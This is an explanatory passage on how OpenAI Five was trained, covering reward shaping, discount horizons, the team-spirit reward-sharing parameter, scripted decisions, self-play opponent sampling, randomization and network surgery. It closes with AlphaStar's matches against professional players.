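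Health comes closest to fitting the formula, since a hero loses reward when it is hurt and regains it when it heals. But the reward is for the plain change in health, without the factor γ. Because of the time factor, a hero also loses more reward for an injury at 10 minutes than it regains for the same recovery at 20 minutes.

The theorem also assumes a single agent, whereas Dota 2 has ten heroes who respond to one another. Later research extended it to games with several players, where potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. That extension doesn't cover OpenAI Five either, because it still requires potentials.

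The shaping could have been harmless even without a guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a converse to the theorem, but it shows only that other kinds of added reward *may* make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's rewards, which probably removed some of the worst incentives, such as prolonging a game so that both teams could earn more gold. The best evidence that the shaped reward conflicted with winning is still the case of the 128 parameters, where training missed a change that won more games.

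### How far ahead the reward counted

Discounting also affected what OpenAI Five learned to do, because a win usually lies much further in the future than the next piece of gold. Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A reward t seconds ahead has a weight of about e^(−t/H), so a reward one horizon away keeps 37 per cent of its value. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds while training OpenAI Five. For Rerun, it used 180 seconds at first and 360 seconds from about the twentieth day.

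| Horizon | Weight of a reward ten minutes away | Present value of a win ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.005% | 0.0002 |
| 180 seconds | 4% | 0.18 |
| 360 seconds | 19% | 0.94 |
| 840 seconds | 49% | 2.4 |

At the shortest horizon, a win ten minutes away had almost no value, so for most of a game the policy learned to collect the intermediate rewards of the next minute or two. This could still make it better at winning, because gold and towers help a team win.

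The horizon can change which choice is best. Suppose that, 20 minutes into a game, a team can either destroy a 3-point tower or take up a position that raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The game will end ten minutes later either way, and no other rewards differ. With the time factor applied, the tower gives each hero 1.08 points. Winning and losing differ by 10 points, so the better position is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3 points, when the game ends. At a horizon of 180 seconds, those 3 points have a present value of 0.11, so destroying the tower is the better choice. At 840 seconds, their present value is 1.47, which makes taking the position better.

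At Rerun's final horizon of 360 seconds, they are worth 0.57, so an agent should also take the tower. Yet Rerun nearly always beat OpenAI Five. Either choices like this one are rare in Dota 2, or shaping and a moderate horizon are good enough in practice. AlphaStar's reward for winning had no discount, so a win counted as much in the first minute of a game as in the last.

To test the effect of the horizon, OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it at several horizons, keeping one at 180 seconds for comparison. The copies with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank towards the end of the range.

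Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could learn actions that maximize rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. In 2018, OpenAI had noted that researchers, including its own, generally expected long horizons to need fundamentally new methods. It compared discounts by their half-life, the time in which a future reward loses half its weight. This is about 69 per cent of the horizon. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

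The experiment doesn't show which distant rewards made the difference. A longer horizon gives more weight to the win, but also to towers and gold several minutes away. The agents may have won more because the reward for winning counted for more in training, or because training could now credit an early investment with the gold it later produced.

OpenAI's other evidence for long-term planning has a similar weakness. In its 2018 post, OpenAI noted that the agent often gave up gold to gather its heroes and attack towers, as professional players do, and took this as support for its belief that the agent was optimizing over a long horizon. But destroying a tower also earned a large reward directly. If five heroes spend a minute destroying a 2.25-point tower, each gains more reward than it would from an extra 300 gold, even if the agent ignores how the tower's loss will affect the game 20 minutes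 later.

### Training on wins alone

OpenAI tested the shaped reward by removing it in a small-scale experiment, so that agents received reward only for the result of the game. These agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, which surprised Berner and colleagues, but they needed far more games to reach a given level than agents with the shaped reward.

The agents trained only on wins reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. OpenAI set random play at zero on this scale, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80 per cent of games. The scripted opponent, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, rated about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated 254. The agents had therefore learned a good deal of Dota 2, but were still far below top human level when the experiment stopped.

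OpenAI also had to change the horizon, so the agents being compared differed in more than their rewards. The agents with the shaped reward used a horizon of 180 seconds, so at the start of a 45-minute game the result would have a weight of about three in ten million. The agents trained on wins alone used a horizon of one hour, which raises the weight to 47 per cent. The longer horizon was sensible, but it adds noise, because everything that happens in the rest of the game affects the return for an early action.

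From watching the games, Berner and colleagues judged that the agents were less effective in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The delay between an action and the game's result may explain this difference. An action in the last few minutes has a fairly clear connection with the result, but one in the first few minutes needs many more games before its effect stands out. An immediate reward for gold or experience helps most with these early actions.

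An earlier experiment in a simpler version of the game, with one hero on each side, gave a similar result. OpenAI reports that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stopped improving for a while midway through training. It reached the level of semi-professional players, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best agent for this version.

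Both results contrast with AlphaStar's ablation without human data, where agents that learned from wins and losses alone ended up below Blizzard's very easy bot. Dota 2 may be more forgiving to a beginner. Its computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base and attack buildings whatever the heroes do, so a game can produce a winner even when the heroes play badly. StarCraft II has no such soldiers, and a player's units don't set out to attack the enemy base unless the player orders them to.

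So OpenAI Five could probably have learned to play reasonably well without shaping, but we don't know whether it could have beaten the world champions. A tenfold slowdown would have turned ten months of training into more than eight years with the same computing power, and the slowdown might have been worse for five heroes than for one.

### How much the reward shaped the play

Berner and colleagues say the agent's style of play was "likely influenced by our shaped reward function". The word "likely" seems right, because the agents trained on wins alone did play differently, but they were also much weaker and had a different horizon. OpenAI reports no experiment that changed only the reward for, say, towers, so we can't confidently trace a particular habit to a particular reward.

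An agent might have learned a rewarded behaviour even without the reward. One example is creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own soldiers to slow them down, so that the fighting starts closer to its own side. OpenAI gave its one-hero agent a special reward for this. Later, a team member left an agent for two-hero teams training while he was on holiday, and came back to find that the extra training time had been enough for it to learn creep blocking without a special reward.

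The list of rewards stayed nearly the same for ten months while the agent's style changed considerably, so the reward weights can't fully explain the change. During those months, OpenAI lengthened the time horizon over which the agent valued future rewards and raised team spirit, the share of each hero's reward that came from the team's average. The agent's opponents, mostly copies of itself, also improved.

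The version of OpenAI Five that first beat amateur teams in 2018 did so despite a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The forum post *jsevillamol's shortform* cites this as evidence against the common view that small errors in a goal become large ones under optimization, but calls the case "hardly conclusive".

The bug is weak evidence because heroes reach level 25 only late in a long game, and the same bug at level 5 would have been a much harder test. At the short horizons of early training, the penalty would hardly have affected what a hero did until the last few minutes before level 25. By then, the main ways to avoid the penalty would have been to stop gaining experience or to end the game, and a team that ends the game by winning also gets 5 points.

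## What did the team-spirit parameter do?

The shaped reward made it easier to identify when a reward was earned. Training a team of five also requires crediting the right hero. The five copies of OpenAI Five's network act at the same time, and a reward may be due to one of them, several together or none.

Team spirit was OpenAI's compromise between individual and shared rewards, a number between 0 and 1 that set how far the team's average replaced a hero's own reward. At 0, each copy would learn only from what its own hero earned and get nothing for helping a teammate earn gold or stay alive. Raising the value to 1 would make all five share everything equally, so each would receive rewards and penalties for events on the other side of the map.

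### Who gets the credit

Write ρᵢ for the reward that hero i earns itself and ρ̄ for the average over the five heroes. With team spirit τ, Berner and colleagues give the hero's final reward as

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose that at some moment one hero earns 2 points, another loses 1 and the other three earn nothing, so the average is 0.2:

| Team spirit | Hero who earned 2 | Each of the three others | Hero who lost 1 | Team total |
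|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 0.06 | −0.64 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Team spirit (τ) changes how reward is divided among the five heroes but not the total, so a reward of 1 earned by one hero still adds up to 1 across the team. Summing the formula over the five heroes gives (1 − τ) times the team's total plus τ times five averages, and five averages equal the total. The average also stays the same, so subtracting the enemy team's average reward works identically at every value of τ.

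Team spirit doesn't change rewards that every hero receives in full, such as those for towers and for winning, because each hero's own reward already equals the team average. It does change the rewards for gold, experience, kills, deaths and health. At a team spirit of τ, a hero keeps a share of 1 − 0.8τ of its own reward from these and gets τ/5 of each teammate's.

This changes what is worth doing. Take the kill from the previous section, worth 1.6 points to the hero who lands the final blow, and suppose a teammate is about to land it. A hero who steals the kill gains 1.6 × (1 − τ) compared with leaving it alone. The value of a hero's own gold also falls relative to a tower:

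| Team spirit | Share kept of own reward | Share of each teammate's reward | Gain from stealing the kill | Own gold worth as much as a 2.25-point tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.60 | 375 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 6% | 1.12 | 493 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 0.32 | 1,042 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1,875 |

*OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, a press report reposted on downes.ca, says the bots first learned to act selfishly and steal kills from each other, then began to work together as OpenAI raised the team-spirit parameter. This fits the formula, but the bots were also getting more practice over the same period, so we can't tell from the report how much each contributed.

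### Why OpenAI started with a low value

Sharing rewards makes each hero's reward a noisier measure of its own actions. Suppose a hero lands a last hit worth 0.4 points just as a teammate in another lane dies and loses 1 point. With full team spirit, both heroes receive −0.12. From this moment alone, the first hero would learn not to land last hits. At a team spirit of 0.3, it would receive 0.24.

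Over many games the accidents average out, but it takes more games. To get a rough idea of how many more, assume that the five heroes' rewards vary equally and independently, and that a hero's action affects only its own reward. The effect of the action on the final reward shrinks to 1 − 0.8τ of its original size, while the four teammates add random variation with a standard deviation 0.4τ times that of one hero's reward. The amount of data needed to measure the effect equally well grows by a factor of

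1 + (0.4τ / (1 − 0.8τ))²

Sharing rewards adds noise to each hero's reward, because part of it now depends on what teammates do. If the five heroes' rewards are independent and equally variable, the total variance of a hero's shared reward is 1.02 times the variance due to its own reward at a team spirit of 0.3, 1.8 times at 0.8 and 5 times at 1. A little sharing therefore adds almost no noise, but complete sharing adds a lot.

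Berner and colleagues say they started with low team spirit because sharing less of the reward reduced the variance of the policy gradient early in training, so each hero got clearer feedback on its basic fighting skills. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) reports a simpler case of the same problem, in which one learning agent played a two-against-two sports game with a scripted teammate. When the agent received 0.8 points whenever either player on its team gained the ball, and lost 0.8 whenever either lost it, it didn't learn to attack or defend usefully. When only its own gains and losses counted, it learned to attack. Adding a penalty for the teammate's losses then produced a defensive player.

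Assuming that a hero's action affects only its own reward is reasonable early in training. OpenAI says that in the first games, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. Once heroes can fight together, though, much of an action's value may appear in a teammate's reward, which counts for little when team spirit is low.

OpenAI wanted team spirit to end at 1 because only then does every action that raises a hero's reward also raise the team's total. Suppose a hero can give up 1 point so that a teammate gains 2, with no effect on the enemy's rewards. The team's total rises by 1. At a team spirit of 0.8, the hero loses 0.36 from its own sacrifice and gains 0.32 from its teammate's points, so it does slightly better by refusing. At 1, it gains 0.2, a fifth of the team's gain.

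### The schedule and the evidence for it

Over its ten months of training, OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Rerun's also started at 0.3 but rose only to 0.8. OpenAI began raising it on about the thirteenth day, when Rerun had a TrueSkill rating of 210, and took a day or two to complete the increase. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.0 later, but Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before then and OpenAI stopped the run. Full reward sharing was evidently not necessary for play at that level, although the two runs differed in too many other ways to show that 0.8 is better than 1.0.

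OpenAI also ran an ablation, training agents with different values of team spirit and comparing how quickly they reached several ratings. It calculated speedup by dividing the number of updated versions of the network that the baseline needed to reach a rating by the number that the tested agent needed. A speedup of 2 means the tested agent learned twice as fast as the baseline.

Up to a rating of about 125, the agent with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest. Agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and at ratings of 150 and 175 the speedup was greatest at 0.5. These results are good evidence for starting low and raising the value as the agents improve. They are not direct evidence for ending at 1, because the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated much higher, at 254. Berner and colleagues only hypothesize that 1.0 works better later in training.

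Rerun's schedule doesn't follow closely from the ablation either. If 0.5 was already better than 0.3 at a rating of 150, waiting until 210 was probably too long, especially as Rerun trained on large batches, which average out more of the noise. Berner and colleagues call the schedule far from optimized. Small differences in the ablation may also be due to chance, because four identical baseline runs in OpenAI's small-scale setup varied by about 2 rating points, and OpenAI lacked the resources to repeat every experiment.

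One item, the Divine Rapier, provides a further hint about the later stages. It falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone, friend or enemy, can pick it up. When OpenAI reproduced its training from scratch with the item available, the agents could enter a downward spiral in which using it made them worse. The original OpenAI Five didn't have this problem. Berner and colleagues suggest that this was because OpenAI had added the Rapier only after raising team spirit to 1. In their view, an item that changes hands makes rewards more variable, which makes it harder to learn a reliable value function. With full sharing, a hero's reward would at least not depend on which teammate held the item. They didn't test this explanation separately.

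The entry "Zero Team Spirit Embedding", in the paper's appendix of "Bloopers", describes an improvement that OpenAI's team got by setting 128 parameters to zero. Early on, OpenAI had picked team spirit at random for each game from four values, hoping that a mixture of very selfish and very selfless games would encourage exploration. The network received a different set of 128 learned parameters as input for each value, so it could distinguish them. OpenAI soon decided that the randomization wasn't helping and turned it off, but its tools couldn't easily remove parameters from the network, so one of the four sets stayed as a constant input. Setting that set to zero changed the network but not how rewards were shared, so it was not an ablation of team spirit.

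The best outside test comes from *Megaverse* (2021), which introduced a fast simulator for agents in three-dimensional worlds. It trained teams of two and four agents, raising team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Team spirit improved results in a tower-building task but made no difference or did harm in every other task, which *Megaverse* attributes to harder credit assignment. OpenAI's formula therefore seems to help only when agents gain enough from cooperating to make up for the noise that sharing adds to their rewards.

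### Other ways to share credit

Averaging gives the same share to a hero who made a kill possible and to one who stood idle in the base. A difference reward, a standard idea in multi-agent learning, instead compares the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had done nothing. Suppose that in the earlier example, one of the three heroes who earned nothing had distracted the enemy, which allowed the first hero to earn its 2 points. Without the distraction, the team's total would have been −1 instead of 1, so the hero who caused it gets a difference reward of 2. Under OpenAI's formula, that hero gets at most 0.2. But difference rewards require an estimate of what would have happened, which in Dota 2 would mean replaying or predicting the game separately for every hero.

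Another approach keeps the reward shared and improves the prediction that training compares it with. A centralized critic is a value function that uses information from the whole team during training, even though each agent later acts on its own observations. Li and colleagues find that this split between training and play is the dominant approach in the games they review. *Two-Bridge*, the StarCraft II benchmark, includes one agent trained with a centralized critic and another trained with QMIX, which learns a value for each unit's action and combines these into one value for the team. QMIX trains only on a single team reward, so it has to infer each unit's contribution from the team's results.

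A centralized critic might have added little to OpenAI Five, since teammates in Dota 2 see the same parts of the map and each copy's value function already received nearly all the information available to the team.

Later game agents have used both mixed and separate rewards. *Lucy-SKG* (2023) describes an agent for Rocket League, a game of football played with cars, that uses OpenAI's formula but also subtracts the opposing team's average reward. The agent beat the leading earlier bots, but the ablations that Li and colleagues summarize concern other parts of its design, so its success is weak evidence for team spirit. The football agents in *Diversity is Strength* (2023) share team rewards, while individual rewards go only to the player who did the task. This resembles OpenAI's rewards with team spirit left at 0.

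*s³* (2026) rejects averaging rewards across a team of language-model agents. It argues that an average would reward each agent for finding the right answer itself, so the agents would work separately and then debate until they agreed. It instead rewards the team if at least one member succeeds. Its objection to averaging applies in part to OpenAI Five, because even at a team spirit of 1, five heroes can raise the average by each collecting gold alone. The shared rewards for towers and winning had to supply the rest of the incentive to cooperate.

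### One agent or five?

OpenAI Five uses five copies of one neural network, with identical parameters. The copies receive nearly identical observations, plus an extra input indicating which hero each one controls. Each copy selects its own action and has its own memory, held in a part of the network called an LSTM that carries information from one step to the next.

Irpan (2018) had expected the problem to need at least some communication, such as telling each copy what the others had just done. He noted that team spirit was the only direct encouragement for teamwork. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, describes it as a substitute for explicit communication channels. That is a little too strong for the final version. For a quarter of the processed inputs, the network took the largest value across the five copies and gave it to all of them before the observations reached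 the memory. Since each copy's inputs included its own previous action, this could have given the copies some information about what their teammates had just done.

Heroes that run on the same parameters can still have different objectives. In self-play, all ten heroes share parameters, yet the two teams' rewards add up to zero. Within a team, training can likewise produce one network that steals kills from teammates for whichever hero it controls. When team spirit was below 1, training used a partly different reward for each of the team's five heroes, so an action could raise one hero's reward while lowering the team's total.

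It is uncertain how long this lasted. OpenAI added the Divine Rapier on 28 November 2018, five months into the run, so team spirit must have reached 1 by then. The version that beat the world champions in April had trained with fully shared rewards for more than four months. But about 84 per cent of the training iterations up to early April came before that addition, so the copies may have had different rewards for most of their learning. Rerun's copies had different rewards throughout.

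Even with the same parameters and the same reward, five copies aren't quite equivalent to a single decision-maker. Suppose two targets are equally good, attacking either one works only if all five heroes join in, and each copy chooses between them with equal probability. Because the copies choose separately, all five will agree only one time in 16. A single controller could make one random choice for the whole team. *Two-Bridge* includes such a controller, which chooses all its units' actions together. OpenAI Five's copies could avoid the problem only by learning a predictable preference for one target or by reacting to each other's first moves. Professional commentator Blitz, quoted in OpenAI's 2018 post, said the bots felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy", which is closer to how the system worked than a single player controlling all five heroes.

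## What else did people decide for OpenAI Five?

OpenAI hardcoded which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought and in what order they learned their abilities, as it mentioned in a June 2018 post. Those are strategic decisions in Dota 2, so PCGamesInsider.biz was wrong to report that month that there was "no hard coding of strategy". Many accounts also say that OpenAI Five learned from self-play alone, and OpenAI's post said that its agents "learn entirely from self-play". OpenAI's claim is roughly right about the network's parameters, which started at random values and changed only through games between the current agent and itself or its past versions.

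### Decisions left to scripts

When OpenAI Five beat the world champions, hand-written rules still made four kinds of decision:

- **Abilities.** Each hero has four spells, which a player improves one step at a time as the hero gains levels. OpenAI Five followed a fixed order for each hero.
- **Purchases.** The script kept each hero stocked with a set of consumable items, such as healing, until a certain time in the game. It bought everything else from a fixed list.
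- **Item swaps.** A hero can use only six of its items at a time and carries up to three more in a backpack. A simple rule kept roughly the most valuable ones in use.
- **The courier.** This unit carries items from the shop to the heroes, and a script controlled all its movements.

OpenAI had originally written the item and ability lists for a rule-based bot. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, who writes under the name Tortedelini, for Dota 2 guides and builds. Human teams usually have their poorest heroes buy shared items, such as the wards that reveal parts of the map. The script did the same, using the network's forecast of which heroes would finish the game with the least wealth.

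OpenAI Five didn't learn to choose its heroes either; people programmed it to choose them by their predicted effect on winning. In a normal match the two teams take turns picking heroes, but in training OpenAI assigned them at random. For matches, OpenAI wrote a program that searched the network's forecasts of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams. On each turn, the program picked the hero that left the highest predicted chance of winning if the opponents made the best possible replies.

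Berner and colleagues say most of the scripts remained for historical reasons. They started by giving the network a few actions, gradually added more, and stopped once the agent was superhuman, although they believed it could play better without the scripts. They contrast this with AlphaStar, which used statistics from human games to help with similar decisions, such as what to build. AlphaStar could depart from a human build order if that helped it win, while OpenAI Five had to follow its scripted list of items to buy.

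Other rules limited the actions that the network did control. The network supported up to 30 basic actions, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Before each choice, filters removed those that weren't available, for example because a spell was still recharging or had no valid target nearby. In the games against the world champions, this left about eight basic actions on average, each with many possible targets. The filters mostly saved the network from learning which actions would do nothing.

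### A smaller version of the game

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and its human opponents had to choose from the same 17. That leaves 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million in the full game. OpenAI also removed four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the system.

In a small experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17. But in a post about the championship match, OpenAI reports that it had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of human players. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI hadn't found out why. It suggested that a new hero might be hard to learn when the other players have already mastered theirs,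 a problem that an experiment on early training wouldn't reveal.

OpenAI Five therefore beat the world champions in a restricted version of the game. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2018 that limiting the heroes made Dota 2 very different from the version that elite teams play.

### Opponents from the agent's own past

OpenAI Five played one in five of its training games against a past version of itself instead of its current policy. OpenAI included these games to prevent forgetting, which it called strategy collapse.

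Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, which set its chance of being the opponent:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σ e^(qⱼ)

The sum runs over all N past versions. Whenever the current agent beat version i, OpenAI's system lowered that version's score:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N · pᵢ)

If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Every ten iterations, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there.

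With three past versions, the numbers might look like this:

| Past version | Score | Chance of selection | Score lost after a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0 | 67% | 0.005 |
| Older | −1 | 24% | 0.014 |
| Oldest | −2 | 9% | 0.037 |

The oldest version loses more points per defeat because it plays less often. If the current agent beats version i with probability xᵢ, the version's expected loss for each game against the pool is

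pᵢ · xᵢ · 0.01 / (N · pᵢ) = 0.01 · xᵢ / N

The selection probability cancels, so a version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats it. Suppose two of the three versions start with equal scores, and the agent beats one 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. After 1,000 games against the pool, the system chooses the harder opponent about 3.8 times as often as the easier one.

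This favours difficult opponents, as AlphaStar's prioritized matchmaking did, but it reacts more slowly when the agent forgets how to beat one. OpenAI's scores never rise, so a version that has become difficult again is chosen more often only as the other scores fall. Yin and colleagues credit the mixture of current and past opponents with making the agent robust to a wide range of opponents, but OpenAI didn't publish an ablation of it.

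OpenAI Five also had no exploiters. It trained only against current and past versions of itself, so it would rarely have faced a strategy it hadn't already tried.

### Random games instead of human ones

OpenAI had discovered this weakness in March 2017, when its first agent for one-hero games could beat scripted bots but got confused against people. OpenAI then began randomly varying the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started beating people. Later, when a test player was beating it consistently, OpenAI increased the variation and the player began to lose. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control, so some of the improvement may have come from extra training.

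OpenAI Five's training involved more than playing earlier versions of itself, as Sahni (2018) pointed out in a blog post. OpenAI also randomized parts of the game, including the heroes on each team, their starting strength and gold, the items they bought, and the health of Roshan, the creature the agents had learned to avoid. This technique, called domain randomization, was also used in robotics, where it helps a policy trained in simulation work on a real machine.

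Berner and colleagues give three reasons for the randomization. An agent is unlikely to discover a skill that requires a long, exact series of actions if every deviation is punished. Repetitive games make the agent more likely to get stuck with a mediocre strategy. The agent also has to be ready for the variety of strategies that people use.

Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar human data for much the same reasons. DeepMind says in its October 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, that there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in StarCraft II without some prior knowledge.

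Replays and randomization solve the exploration problem differently. A replay shows the agent the whole sequence, including steps that help only later. Randomization changes the game so that an incomplete attempt sometimes succeeds, as when a weak team happens to meet a Roshan with very little health. Designers who use it this way have to notice what the agent is failing to learn and find a way to make that easier, whereas replays can teach skills that nobody has singled out. But randomization doesn't bias the agent towards a human style of play.

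Lane assignments came closest to telling the agent what strategy to use. At one stage, OpenAI noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded with the random lane assignments and the penalty for ignoring them, which applied until a randomly chosen time in each training game.

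This resembles AlphaStar's use of z, the summary of a human strategy. Both systems gave the network a plan as an extra input and adjusted its reward by how well it followed the plan. AlphaStar's plans came from human games. OpenAI's were random, but the decision to spread the heroes out reflected a human view of how to play Dota 2 well.

The lane assignments may not have been necessary. In a later ablation, agents trained without them learned almost as well. But that experiment covered only early training and used a more developed system than the one that had got stuck, so the assignments could still have helped when OpenAI introduced them. Berner and colleagues report no similar tests for the randomized items or starting conditions.

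The random items also brought in a little human data. In training games, the script removed some items from its standard lists and added others, drawn according to how often people bought them for that hero. In a footnote, Berner and colleagues call this the only part of the system that relied on data from human games, although they say elsewhere that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data". The influence was probably small, because the purchase data affected what heroes carried in training but the network never learned to predict or copy a human action.

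### Surgery on a trained network

While OpenAI Five was training, Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items, observations and actions. Many of these changes altered the size or meaning of the network's inputs and outputs, which would normally require training a new network from scratch. OpenAI instead modified the trained network to fit, which it called "surgery", and continued training. It did this more than twenty times in ten months.

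OpenAI wanted the modified network to play exactly as before. Suppose one part of the network calculates 0.5a + 0.2b from two inputs, and OpenAI wants to add a third input, c. It gives c a weight of zero, so the calculation becomes 0.5a + 0.2b + 0c. The result is the same whatever the value of c, but further training can move the new weight away from zero if c is useful.

Enlarging the network's memory was harder, because its contents feed back into it at the next step. If all the new weights started at zero, the added memory units would stay identical throughout training, but large random weights would disrupt the agent's play. OpenAI used the largest random values that didn't noticeably lower the agent's rating. In August 2018, this change doubled the size of the memory and increased the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.

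In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) describe a way to automate part of this work by tracing which parameters each input affects. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had beaten the world champions, their method could carry over 98.68 per cent of the network's parameters.

Giving a network a new decision to make can cause problems even if it otherwise plays as before. Buyback, for example, lets a player pay gold to bring a dead hero back into the game immediately. A script originally decided when to use it. When OpenAI handed this decision to the network all at once, the network chose worse than the script had. Because the same network controlled both teams, allies and enemies both misused buyback. The agent adapted its whole strategy to such games, and its overall skill dropped significantly.

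Berner and colleagues think the agent would probably have recovered, but perhaps only after repeating a lot of training. They solved the problem by introducing the new action in a few training games at first and slowly raising the share to 100 per cent. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. An agent sometimes learned early on never to use other new actions, so it never found the few situations in which they would have helped.

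### Rerun and the training path

To check how well surgery had worked, OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games. The run lasted about two months and took about 150 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five up to the championship match. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day. The totals exclude the computing power needed to play the training games.)

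Restarting training after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months at Rerun's pace, although OpenAI would presumably have made fewer changes in that case. Surgery saved a lot of time, but OpenAI Five levelled off well below the skill that Rerun reached with a fifth of the computation, even though both were trained with the same algorithm and kind of reward.

The surgeries may not explain the whole gap between OpenAI Five and Rerun, because the two runs also differed in other ways. People repeatedly experimented with OpenAI Five's training settings while it ran. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, they kept changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, in the hope of a sudden improvement. OpenAI Five lost both its games at the tournament. Rerun had a simpler schedule based on what OpenAI had learned from the first run.

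Rerun also had an advantage in the test games. It had trained entirely in the final environment, whereas OpenAI Five had switched to Dota 2 version 7.21 on 5 April 2019 and stopped training on 22 April. Berner and colleagues warn that agents do better on the version of the game they trained on. This probably doesn't account for a 98 per cent win rate, but it makes the difference in general skill harder to judge.

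OpenAI had successive versions of Rerun estimate the chances of winning throughout one game from the championship match. Their estimates converged on OpenAI Five's, even though the two agents had learned from separate sets of training games.

Rerun used the same kind of shaped reward, scripts and training environment that OpenAI had developed during the first run. Berner and colleagues say they couldn't have trained Rerun without what they had learned from that run, so its 150 petaflop/s-days of compute don't include the effort of discovering what worked.

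The order in which an agent encounters parts of the game can also matter, though Berner and colleagues had seen no reason to expect this. Under the heading "Learning path dependency", they report that the Divine Rapier harmed agents trained with it from the start but not OpenAI Five, which encountered it later. When OpenAI repeated the from-scratch run with the Rapier banned, the agents kept improving.

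## What does the agents' play show about what they had learned to pursue?

How DeepMind and OpenAI trained their agents doesn't settle what the agents had learned to pursue, if anything. The other evidence comes from the agents' games against people and, for OpenAI Five, from attempts to read the network's memory.

An agent may make a good move because it expects the move to help win the game, or because it expects to gain something sooner that training also rewarded, such as gold or the destruction of a tower. It may also be repeating an action that worked in similar situations, without predicting the result. AlphaStar, which was trained on human replays, may be doing what people usually do in that situation. A strong agent would make mostly good moves in any of these cases, so ordinary wins barely help to show which explanation is right. Mistakes, wasted actions and changes of style are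 more useful evidence.

### AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues note that this version had looser limits on how fast it could act than the final one. It also had no camera, so it could observe every visible unit on the map at once, while a person sees only what is on the screen.

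In DeepMind's January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, TLO says the agent "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", while MaNa was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". TLO's comment suggests that reinforcement learning had taken AlphaStar beyond the human replays, and MaNa's suggests that it had kept much of what it learned by imitating them. Both could be right, especially since each man played several agents from the league. According to the news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one agent relied on large numbers of Disruptors and others on Stalkers. The variety the players saw therefore doesn't show that any single agent was adapting to them.

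DeepMind then trained a new agent that had to move a camera around the map. After seven days it was rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost level with an agent that didn't use a camera. MaNa beat the new agent in a live exhibition game. The agent massed Stalkers, which are mobile ranged units. MaNa scouted carefully and built an overpowering army of Immortals, which are slower but very effective against Stalkers.

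This loss looks like the result of habit, because an agent choosing its army to win this particular game would have had good reason to build something else once it saw the Immortals. But the agent might also have been trying to win and misjudged what would work, if well-controlled Stalkers had usually been enough in the league. Researchers could test this by replaying the position with different enemy armies and checking whether the agent's choice of units changed. One game is also very little evidence, and MaNa had already played five games against related agents that he could learn from.

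### Did AlphaStar inherit useless clicks from people?

AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than the professionals it beat, although many viewers thought it had won through speed. It made 277, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose figure is inflated by rapid-fire keys. DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's low rate partly to imitation, since it had first learned from human replays and so copied their pace.

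Averages can hide short bursts, though, and a StarCraft battle may be over in seconds. In an analysis summarized in the forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, Aleksi Pietikäinen found that AlphaStar had exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 per minute for fractions of a second. DeepMind later updated its own post to clarify that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

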